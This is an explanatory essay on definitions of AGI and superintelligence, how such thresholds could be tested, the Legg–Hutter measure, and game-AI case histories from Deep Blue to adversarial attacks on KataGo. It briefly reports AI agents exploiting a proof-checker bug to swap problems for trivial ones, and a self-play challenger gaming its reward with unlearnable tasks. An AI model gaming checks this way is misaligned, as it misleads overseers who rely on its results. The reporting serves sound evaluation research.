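Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. No machine can do that at tic-tac-toe, because a careful player can always force a draw. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this problem by requiring a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. He added that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent.

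### The threshold in "From AGI to ASI"

Genewein and colleagues set their threshold for ASI at tens of thousands of experts rather than all of humanity. They liken a group of that size to an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. If 20,000 experts spent ten years on one problem, they would put in 200,000 person-years of work. An ASI would have to reliably do better than that group and finish within about a year.

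The group can leave a task to a single member. If one brilliant person does the task better than a crowd, as is perhaps the case with writing a novel, the ASI has to beat that person. The bar is this high partly because an ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. With a lower bar, someone would have to decide whether to compare the copies with a person or with an organization.

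The experts are still well equipped when limited to 2010 technology. Vinge already thought in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test that existed at the time.

Genewein and colleagues considered a second definition, "human obsolescence", under which an AI is an ASI once it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They rejected it partly because the bar could be quite a bit higher, since people might keep adding something to a very capable AI for a long time. The name also suggests that people would no longer matter, but it would still take people to get an ASI to produce things they find worthwhile.

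Since an AGI only has to match the median human, the distance from AGI to ASI on this scale is very large. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system between the two, with expert-level performance across a broad set of tasks, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are too narrow to qualify even as this intermediate kind of system.

### One system under each definition

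Suppose an AI's work in every field is as good as the best living expert's, but no better. It works 50 times faster than the expert, so it does a year's work in about a week. For now, only one copy is running.

| Term | Does the system qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (1965) | only if speed counts | the quality of its work ties with the best expert's |
| Weak superhumanity (1993) and weak superintelligence (1998) | yes | it thinks at a human level, but faster |
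| Strong superhumanity (1993) and strong superintelligence (1998) | no | it has no ideas beyond the reach of the best expert |
| Speed superintelligence (2014) | not quite | 50 times is less than two orders of magnitude |
| Strong superintelligence (2014) | no | humanity combined does far more |
| Superintelligence (2016) | no | it ties with the best humans in many domains |
| AGI (2026) | yes | it is far above the median human |
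| ASI (2026) | no | one copy does too little work |

Even though the system doesn't meet Good's definition, it might still set off the intelligence explosion he predicted, because it could work on AI design 50 times as fast as the best human designer.

A system that thinks as well as the best people but 50 times as fast doesn't fit any of Yudkowsky's grades well. It is far better than par-human, but a weakly superhuman system has to beat the best people most of the time, and without a time limit this one only matches them. In speed chess it would probably be strongly superhuman, because it would have the equivalent of 50 times as long to think about each move.

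Whether the system beats the group in the ASI threshold depends on how well the problem can be divided. If every step depends on the previous one, 20,000 experts are hardly faster than one, and the system would easily beat them by doing ten years of such work in 73 days. If the work can be divided evenly among the experts, the group can put in its full 200,000 person-years, while the system does the equivalent of only 50 in a year and falls short by a factor of 4,000.

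Its owner could make up that difference in volume by running 4,000 copies. Genewein and colleagues count a collective of copies as a single ASI, so the same program could be far from the threshold or close to it, depending on how many computers are available. They regard it as an open question how much more capable a group of AGIs would be than its members, and on which kinds of problem. The extra copies in this example would do more work but might not have better ideas.

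Physical experiments would also slow the system down. If waiting for results takes up a fifth of a research project, doing everything else 50 times faster makes the whole project only about 4.6 times faster. To make the project ten times faster, waiting could take up no more than about 8% of the original time. In laboratory science, even a very large number of copies could therefore miss the time limit unless they found ways to need fewer experiments or run them in parallel.

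### Which thresholds could anyone test?

Speed is the easiest property to test. Researchers can give an AI and a group of experts the same assignments, time both, and have judges grade the results without knowing who produced which.

Yudkowsky's middle grades are testable wherever there is a clear winner and enough trials. Suppose an AI plays the best human player 100 times at a game without draws and wins 60. Evenly matched players would each win 50 on average, with a standard error of 5, so this is fairly good evidence that the AI is better. Winning four games out of six would be very weak evidence. Proving that a system is optimal is feasible only in simple domains. Anyone can check every line of play in tic-tac-toe, but chess has so many possible games that Genewein and colleagues do not expect even an ASI to play provably perfect chess.

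Under a definition that covers all intellectual activities, a claim of superintelligence is easier to refute than to confirm. No finite test includes every activity, but one activity at which a person does better disqualifies a machine. According to Yudkowsky, a superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but no person should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low. People should also be unable to find a plan that serves its goals better than the one it chose, although checking this would require knowing its goals.

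Qualitative superiority in the 1998 sense may be impossible to establish. A direct test would require speeding up a human mind and letting it work on a problem for thousands of years. Even if an AI solved a problem that had defeated people for decades, and people checked the solution, they might have solved it themselves with more time. The 2014 threshold is also hard to test, because nobody can set all of humanity to work on one problem.

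A literal test of the ASI threshold is also infeasible. At an assumed cost of $100,000 per person-year, 20,000 experts working for ten years would cost $20 billion for a single problem, and they would have to forget everything discovered since 2010. Researchers could instead choose problems on which a whole field made little progress over a decade, and see whether an AI can solve them within a year. They would need to choose the problems in advance and from many domains, because otherwise they might pick out only the AI's successes.

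The human obsolescence definition would be easier to test, at least on individual tasks. Researchers could compare an AI working alone with the same AI working alongside experts. If the experts improve the results, the AI has not met the definition. A tie on an easy task such as arithmetic would mean little, because even a calculator gains nothing from human help there.

Even so, Genewein and colleagues say that designing a finite, practical benchmark for general superhuman intelligence is an unsolved problem. Beyond human level, there are no human solutions to compare answers with, and people can't grade the work fast enough. One option is to have AIs compete against each other or set each other problems. Another is to measure progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, but the results are slow and noisy.

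AI systems can also cheat on automatically graded tests. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), who had a group of AI agents prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Several other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. Genewein and colleagues think that AI monitors of this kind could help prevent such cheating, provided they could resist collusion and persuasion.

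## Does surpassing humans domain by domain add up to general ability?

By most of the definitions above, an AGI or a superintelligence has to succeed in many domains. One could therefore count each domain in which AI has surpassed people, such as chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins, as a step towards general intelligence. People who reason this way may be making quite different assumptions, and evidence against one assumption may not count against the others.

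### Three versions of the inference

The simplest assumption is that general ability is the sum of abilities in separate domains. *A Definition of AGI* comes close to this view, since its AGI scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 combine results from a battery of cognitive tests. As with Google DeepMind's levels, the result depends on which tasks are chosen and how their scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the ordinary average because it hides imbalance. A system that scores 90, 90 and 10 in three domains averages 63, which is higher than a system that scores 60 in all three. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, gives the unbalanced system 43 and the balanced one 60.

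The abilities also have to belong to one system. Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaFold are separate programs, and putting all three on one computer would not help with a fourth task. Legg and Hutter warn in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that a machine might get a respectable IQ score by combining special-purpose algorithms for shapes, number sequences and verbal analogies, yet be almost useless at anything else. Because the sum view is partly a definition, no single experiment could refute it. But it would be seriously weakened if equally sensible lists of domains led to different conclusions, or if a system passed everything on the list and then failed at ordinary tasks missing from it.

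Other people think of general ability as one underlying ability that causes success in many domains. Psychologists have some evidence for this in humans, because people who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at others. Charles Spearman named this pattern the g-factor, for "general intelligence". If machines had such an ability, success on one demanding test would be good evidence of how they would do in untested domains.

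For that to work, the ability has to exist in the machine, not only in the people psychologists designed the test for. (Whether AI benchmark scores have a general factor of their own is a separate question, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using the research on human tests.) One check is to train a system further in one domain and see whether it improves in domains the extra training didn't cover. If it doesn't, what it gained was not a common ability.

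One can also argue from the track record alone that AI has surpassed people in one domain after another, so it will probably surpass them in the next. This argument does not require a general system, since engineers could build a specialist program for each domain, but it does require the remaining domains to resemble the earlier ones. Suppose there are 100 domains, AI developers can score results quickly and automatically in 40 of them, and AI has surpassed people in 30 of those 40. That excellent record would provide little evidence about the other 60 domains, where feedback is slow or disputed. The argument would look much weaker if some domains stayed out of reach for decades despite equal effort.

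Deep Blue's win means something different under each assumption. If general ability is the sum of abilities in separate domains, the win added chess to the total. If general ability is a common ability used across domains, the win was no evidence of it, because the machine could only play chess. If AI's past successes make future ones more likely, the win might have made a later win at Go more likely, but it was little evidence about success in, for example, nursing.

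### The case against a single scale

Saying that AI is getting "nearer" to general intelligence also assumes a scale for measuring the distance. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any such scale is arbitrary. They criticize the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence depend on the same model because they need a ranking for the vertical axis.

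Human level is the most important mark on the scale, but what counts as human level shifts. Chess, for example, came to matter less after Deep Blue's win. The standard is also centered on one species. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they do badly at human tasks such as spelling, but nobody uses them as the standard. People have very limited working memory, read slowly and forget much of what they learn, and they would do poorly on an equally unfair test built around other animals' strengths, such as dolphins' echolocation.

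"Human level" is also vague, because people and machines have different mixes of strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a researcher who lists every type of cognitive task, weights them and combines the results into one score, perhaps with a penalty for serious weaknesses. This "Model X" might rate a system's intelligence at 3.56, but they think there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

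The scale could still work if tasks shared a common underlying ability, because the tasks that drew on it most could then be the ones counted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that even humans have such an ability, citing the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people have a set of more specific aptitudes. This is the weaker part of their case, because Legg and Hutter point out that many psychologists accept a hierarchy with g, or general intelligence, at the top and specialized abilities below it. But the argument does not depend on Gardner, because even if IQ tests, like the bar exam, are a good proxy for broad ability in people, they may be a poor one in machines.

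Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. This capacity varies along an enormous number of dimensions because there are so many possible goals and environments. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways unfamiliar from people. An image classifier that usually labels pictures correctly may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Such an error does not show that the system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. Likewise, an outstanding result on one kind of task does not show that a system has broad abilities.

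Although the choice of weights is arbitrary, some comparisons don't depend on it. If a new model is at least as good as its predecessor at every task and better at some, it will score higher overall under any weights that count every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. The weights determine which side comes out ahead when each is better at some tasks, as is usually the case when researchers compare AI with people.

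### Savant systems and human-like AGI

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), in which the philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AIs that far surpass people in some ways and have significant deficits in others. Her main examples are chatbots, which can write ten pages in seconds and draw on much of the internet, but also make up answers and tell users what they want to hear.

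Schneider still counts chatbots as general intelligences because, like dogs and octopuses, they combine different kinds of information and respond flexibly to new situations. But they are not what she calls "strict AGI", which is AI whose performance on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's.

Schneider describes a Standard View in which AGI comes first and then rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence. She thinks the human-like stage may never happen. Developers have good reason to fix a chatbot's deficits, but little apparent reason to remove its superhuman abilities just to satisfy a definition. A savant system could therefore become superintelligent without ever being human-like, and anyone waiting for human-like AI as a warning would miss the transition.

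This argument works well against strict AGI, but most definitions of AGI set a minimum and don't require a match with human abilities. An AI that exceeds people in virtually every domain also meets the median-human threshold of Genewein and colleagues, whose sequence has no human-like stage either.

Even with a minimum standard for each domain, a system might reach AGI and superintelligence at the same time. Suppose AGI requires at least median human performance in all ten domains on a list, and a system is superhuman in nine but below the median in the tenth. A single improvement that makes it superhuman in the tenth would make it both an AGI and a superintelligence.

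### Does a rising system have to cross human level?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject one defense of the usual sequence, that anything rising from below human level to above it must cross human level somewhere. They agree that this would follow if there were a single scale, just as a hiker who climbs a mountain must pass the three-quarter mark, whatever the path. But they argue that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

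A small invented example shows how much of the reply survives. A person scores 50 at both factual recall and long-term planning. An AI system improves in three stages:

| Stage | Recall | Planning | Average with equal weights | Average if planning counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 |
| Middle | 90 | 20 | 55 | 37.5 |
| Late | 95 | 60 | 77.5 | 68.75 |

With equal weights, the system passes the person's score of 50 between the early and middle stages. If planning counts three times as much, it passes that score between the middle and late stages. By the end, the system is ahead under any weighting because it is better than the person at both tasks.

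So a system that ends up above human level must cross that level on each scale, but the date of the crossing depends on the scale. This system need not seem human-like when it crosses, since its abilities are never nearly as even as the person's. Because developers release models one at a time, there may never be a model at exactly human level on any of these scales.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

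The best answer to the charge of arbitrariness would be to derive the weights from a principle. Legg and Hutter attempted this in 2007. They describe intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is almost the same as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition. The two pairs of authors therefore agree about what intelligence is, and disagree about whether anyone can weight the environments in a principled way. Legg and Hutter's formula is:

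Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be a program, a person or anything else that chooses its next action in light of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Chess can be an environment, with a reward for winning. The rewards define the goal.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.
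- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, for example, because a short loop can print it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
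- Σ means that the weighted rewards are added up over all the environments, and the total, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, to justify giving simple environments more weight. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. The test counts only 10 as correct because it comes from the simpler rule.

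Under this measure, Deep Blue has very low intelligence. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess carries little weight because it is so complex, and the machine does badly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, usually repeats the best one and sometimes tries something at random. That program would play chess very badly, but it can learn simple regularities in a great many environments. Legg and Hutter are less sure about people, whose brains are specialized for information from the human senses, but suggest that humans may not score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms.

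The ranking of two agents can still depend on the reference machine. The next example has only three tasks, with invented rewards and unrealistically short programs. The agent predicts which of two alternating lights will come on, escapes a small maze, and plays chess. On an ordinary machine, the shortest program is 1 bit long for the lights, 2 for the maze and 3 for chess. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, it is 1 bit long for chess, 2 for the lights and 3 for the maze.

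| Task | General learner's reward | Chess specialist's reward | Weight on the ordinary machine | Weight on the chess machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Maze | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Chess | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

On the ordinary machine, the learner scores 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.0125 = 0.6125 and the specialist scores 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.1125 = 0.2625. On the chess machine, the learner scores 0.225 + 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.35 and the specialist scores 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.45 = 0.525. Switching machines makes the specialist count as more intelligent than the learner, although neither agent has changed.

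Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen. They argued that any reference machine can imitate any other by using a translation program, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of that program. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. But complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of more than 10<sup>30</sup>. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A 100-bit translation program could therefore change the weights of nearly all the environments that determine the score.

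*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed how bad the problem can get. It describes an environment where one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent that makes the right first choice scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001. The paper also proves that for any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on one machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

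Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. A definition could require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

The measure does show that a single scale of general intelligence is coherent. Given a reference machine, every agent has a definite score, although nobody can calculate it exactly because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. The measure also gives a clear reason to rank a broad but mediocre learner above a brilliant specialist, at least when the reference machine doesn't have that specialty built in.

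It does not establish that these are the right weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Someone might also reasonably care more about performance in our world than across all computable worlds. Genewein and colleagues mention that the measure could be restricted to tasks of current and future human interest. That would make it more relevant, but someone would have to decide which tasks interest humans, which would bring back the human-centered standard that Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to.

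Ordinary milestones do not fit easily into the formula either, because it scores what an agent earns over its whole lifetime, including while it is still learning. A finished model's exam result mostly reflects learning that has already taken place. According to Genewein and colleagues, evaluations should therefore cover a language model's architecture together with its training method, not the finished model.

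### General relative to which tasks?

Majumdar (2026) concludes in *The Relativity of AGI* that generality is always relative to a distribution of tasks, meaning a set of tasks and how likely each one is to come up. On this account, the claim that a system is an AGI is incomplete unless it also specifies the tasks and their probabilities, how to score performance, and how much computing power, time and other resources the system may use. Majumdar lists nine requirements for an AGI, including breadth, learning a new task quickly, and transferring experience from one task to another.

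Part of the argument comes from the "no free lunch" results in learning theory, which show that all learning methods perform the same when averaged equally over every possible problem. One method can therefore be better than another only if some problems are given more weight than others. Legg and Hutter agree, and say the results do not undermine their measure because it weights problems unequally. Any claim that one learner is more general than another therefore depends on the weights.

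Majumdar also proves that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. In the proof, each distribution contains only one task, and the agent scores above the pass mark on one and below it on the other. This shows that the choice of distribution can matter, but a single task hardly tests generality. A given system might still get the same result under every broad distribution that anyone would seriously propose.

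A second theorem concerns fragility. Majumdar states that if a system fails at any task, arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can make it lose its AGI status. The proof works only for changes larger than the failure rate that the definition allows, so it does not support such a strong claim. A system is fragile in this sense only if its failure rate is already close to the limit. Suppose an AGI may fail on up to 5% of tasks. A system that fails on 1% would lose its status only if about 4% of the probability shifted onto tasks it fails, while a system that fails on 4.9% could lose it after a shift of little more than 0.1%.

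If an evaluator may choose any distribution over a fixed list of tasks, the lowest average score an agent can receive is its score on its worst task. A system that scores 95% on ten tasks and 5% on an eleventh is guaranteed only 5%. Everyone is very bad at something, so requiring generality under every possible distribution would rule out humans as well as machines.

Claims about generality can still be informative if they come with a stated distribution of tasks. Inflation rates also depend on the chosen basket of goods, but economists publish the basket, and when prices rise sharply, most sensible baskets show it. An evaluator of AI could similarly publish the tasks and weights, and report how far the weights would have to move to change the verdict. In the example of the learner and the chess specialist, if the lights and the maze count equally, the specialist comes out ahead only when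 chess has more than about 41% of the total weight, which few people would give it in a test of general ability.

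## Case histories from games: Deep Blue, AlphaGo and their successors

A win at chess or Go is weak evidence of how general the winning program is, but it can still matter if the method behind it works on other problems. It therefore helps to judge a milestone in games by both what else the program could do and what else its makers could build with the same method.

### Deep Blue

In 1958 the early AI researchers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that a successful chess machine would get at the core of human intellect. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", often compared chess to the fruit fly. Geneticists study fruit flies because the flies are easy to breed and findings about them apply to other organisms, and McCarthy hoped that chess would be similarly useful for studying thinking.

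In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue succeeded by searching. A chess program of this kind tries each legal move, each reply to it, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the end of these sequences, then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself. This procedure is called minimax. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves most of the work. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees it a score of at least +1, and then finds that the opponent has a reply to a second move that would leave the program at −3. It can drop the second move without examining any other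 replies, because that reply already makes it worse than the first.

The scores came from an evaluation function that IBM's engineers built by hand with the help of grandmasters. It had about 8,000 features, such as king safety, and the team built it into custom chips. Deep Blue had 480 of these chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001) wrote in *A Gamut of Games* that humans examine two a second, and he admired the champions for holding out so long. Deep Blue also had a database of known openings and of endings with five or fewer pieces.

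Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. In the rematch in May 1997, Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. IBM then retired it, so those six games are the only evidence that it was the better player.

Hofstadter had changed his mind by then. After Deep Blue won a single game in the 1996 match, he told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an airplane flies without flapping its wings.

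Deep Blue could not have played even checkers, and nothing from the machine itself carried over to other tasks. Its method, minimax search, was more widely useful but old. KQED notes that minimax dates from 1928, that programmers made it more efficient in the 1950s and 1960s, and that Deep Blue added no general innovation that improved on it much. Programs of the same type were already playing checkers and Othello at championship level.

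They were hopeless at Go. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a typical Go position about 250. Without pruning, looking six moves ahead in chess (counting each side's moves separately) means examining 35<sup>6</sup> or about 1.8 billion sequences, which would take Deep Blue about nine seconds. In Go, it means examining 250<sup>6</sup> or about 2.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> sequences, which would take two weeks at the same speed. Pruning helps in both games, but the Go search is still far larger. Programmers also didn't know how to write a good evaluation function for Go, because the value of a stone depends on distant parts of the board.

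So chess had not served AI research as fruit flies had served genetics, which was McCarthy's comparison. In 1997 he complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast fruit flies.

### AlphaGo

Go became the next, harder test. A few months after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go, but it took 19 years. As late as 2015, many researchers thought a win was a decade away. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1.

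DeepMind's solution was to learn the parts that nobody could write by hand. AlphaGo used neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers that training sets. Training had three steps:

1. A policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions. It eventually guessed the next move correctly 57% of the time.
2. A copy of that network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose the kinds of moves that had led to wins.
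3. A value network learned from new self-played games to look at a position and estimate who would win.

During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which examines only a small number of promising lines. In each round of the search, the program followed the most promising moves from the current position until it reached a position it had not examined before. It added that position to its tree of possibilities and used the policy network to suggest moves from there. It then evaluated the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, and used this number to update the average result of every move that led there. After many thousands of rounds, it played the move it had examined most often.

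The method has to balance good moves against neglected ones. AlphaGo did this by giving each move the following score and always choosing the highest:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has tried all the moves in that position together, and c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. With c = 1 and N = 100, three invented moves might look like this:

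| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus for neglect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 79 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.2 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

The search tries B next, even though the policy network gives A a higher probability, because B has done as well as A and the search has explored it less. C gets the largest bonus, but not enough to make up for its poor results so far.

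AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game became famous because it broke with centuries of accepted wisdom. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it about one time in 10,000. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the move as evidence that systems trained on rewards can discover new knowledge and don't just recombine what people have done. That seems right about Go, and human players have since learned from the program's style, but the move doesn't show that such systems can be original outside Go. In the fourth game, AlphaGo misjudged the position after Lee's 78th move and lost.

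The trained program could only play Go. In 2016 it was also hard to tell how widely the method would apply, because it relied on a large supply of expert games and on input features its designers had chosen for Go.

### AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's next three systems answered much of that question by removing one kind of help after another.

| System | Learns from human games | Design specific to one game | Needs the rules to look ahead | Games the method covered |
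|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | no | partly | yes | 1 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | no | very little | yes | 3 |
| MuZero (2019) | no | very little | no | 60 |

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. It had one network for both policy and value, and it improved because a search finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training taught the network to imitate the search's choices and predict the winner, so the next search started from a better network. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, so the human data was apparently unnecessary. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that learning by self-play is faster than starting with grandmasters' games.

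AlphaGo Zero still relied on the symmetry of Go, in which rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change what a position is worth. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero didn't rely on it, and learned Go, chess and shogi with the same algorithm. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It examined only about 60,000 positions a second, less than a three-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate, because its network was much better at picking out the moves worth examining.

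MuZero no longer needed the rules to look ahead. It learned one function that turns what it observes into an internal summary, another that predicts how a move will change the summary and what reward will follow, and a third that suggests moves and estimates the final result. The summary did not have to resemble a board as long as the predictions were accurate. MuZero was given the legal moves in the actual position, but not their consequences. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a record for average performance on 57 Atari video games.

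DeepMind trained a new MuZero network for each game, as it had with AlphaZero, so each network was as narrow as AlphaGo's. But the method became far more general between 2016 and 2019. If a milestone is supposed to show that systems built by the same methods will succeed at other tasks, AlphaGo was a much better milestone than Deep Blue, although that only became clear later.

In all 60 games, though, a computer can play very quickly, start again after every mistake and measure exactly how well it did. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself during training. At an hour per game, that would take one person about 5,000 years without a break. Few jobs allow nearly that much practice. MuZero also scored zero at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to complete a long series of steps before earning any points, so random exploration rarely finds anything to learn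 from.

Self-play has continued to spread to other games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game in which players can't see the whole map. It learned without human examples, stayed at the top of the public rankings for two months and beat the strongest human players. Like AlphaZero, the agent learned through self-play, but it used a different learning algorithm.

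Outside games, the record is more mixed. DeepMind adapted MuZero to choose compression settings for YouTube videos, which reduced the videos' size by about 4%, and adapted AlphaZero to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. In both cases, its researchers had turned the problem into a game that could be scored automatically.

Turning a problem into a game can also go wrong. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) considers a setup in which one AI, the challenger, sets programming tasks for another, the solver. The challenger gets the most reward when the solver rarely succeeds, but is penalized if the solver never does. The solver gets eight attempts. If each has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the challenger is penalized. At 20%, that happens only 17% of the time. The challenger therefore does best by aiming for a modest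 success rate.

But it can hit that target without teaching the solver anything. For example, a task that depended on guessing a number from one to five would give a 20% success rate forever. The paper shows that a sufficiently clever challenger has several strategies like this, and that progress stops once it uses them. Two Go players can't get stuck in quite this way because the rules fix what they are competing at, and each can only win by beating the other. In software, someone has to fix what the challenger and solver compete at, and the paper recommends tying the tasks closely to real material and limiting self-play.

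### Is a superhuman Go program better than every human?

Self-play has a weakness even in Go. KataGo, a free program that professionals use to analyze their games, learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

In ordinary self-play, a program learns from both sides of its games. Wang and colleagues' adversary played only against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but not inspect its internals. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

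The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that computers use. To block this, Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. They then trained another adversary.

The new adversary found a real weakness in KataGo's play. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then slowly surrounded and captured it. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary was trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions per move and played well beyond human strength.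 It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals at Go, but amateurs easily beat the adversary. These players therefore can't be ranked in a single order of strength.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Others have repeated the attack against several rival programs.

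KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with ring-shaped groups to its training. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defense and two others against newly trained adversaries. The results from both papers look like this:

| Version of KataGo or similar program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
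|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more again | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
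| After nine rounds of attack and defense | separate new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | separate new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network design | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. It makes this mistake even though it trained with that rule and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids.

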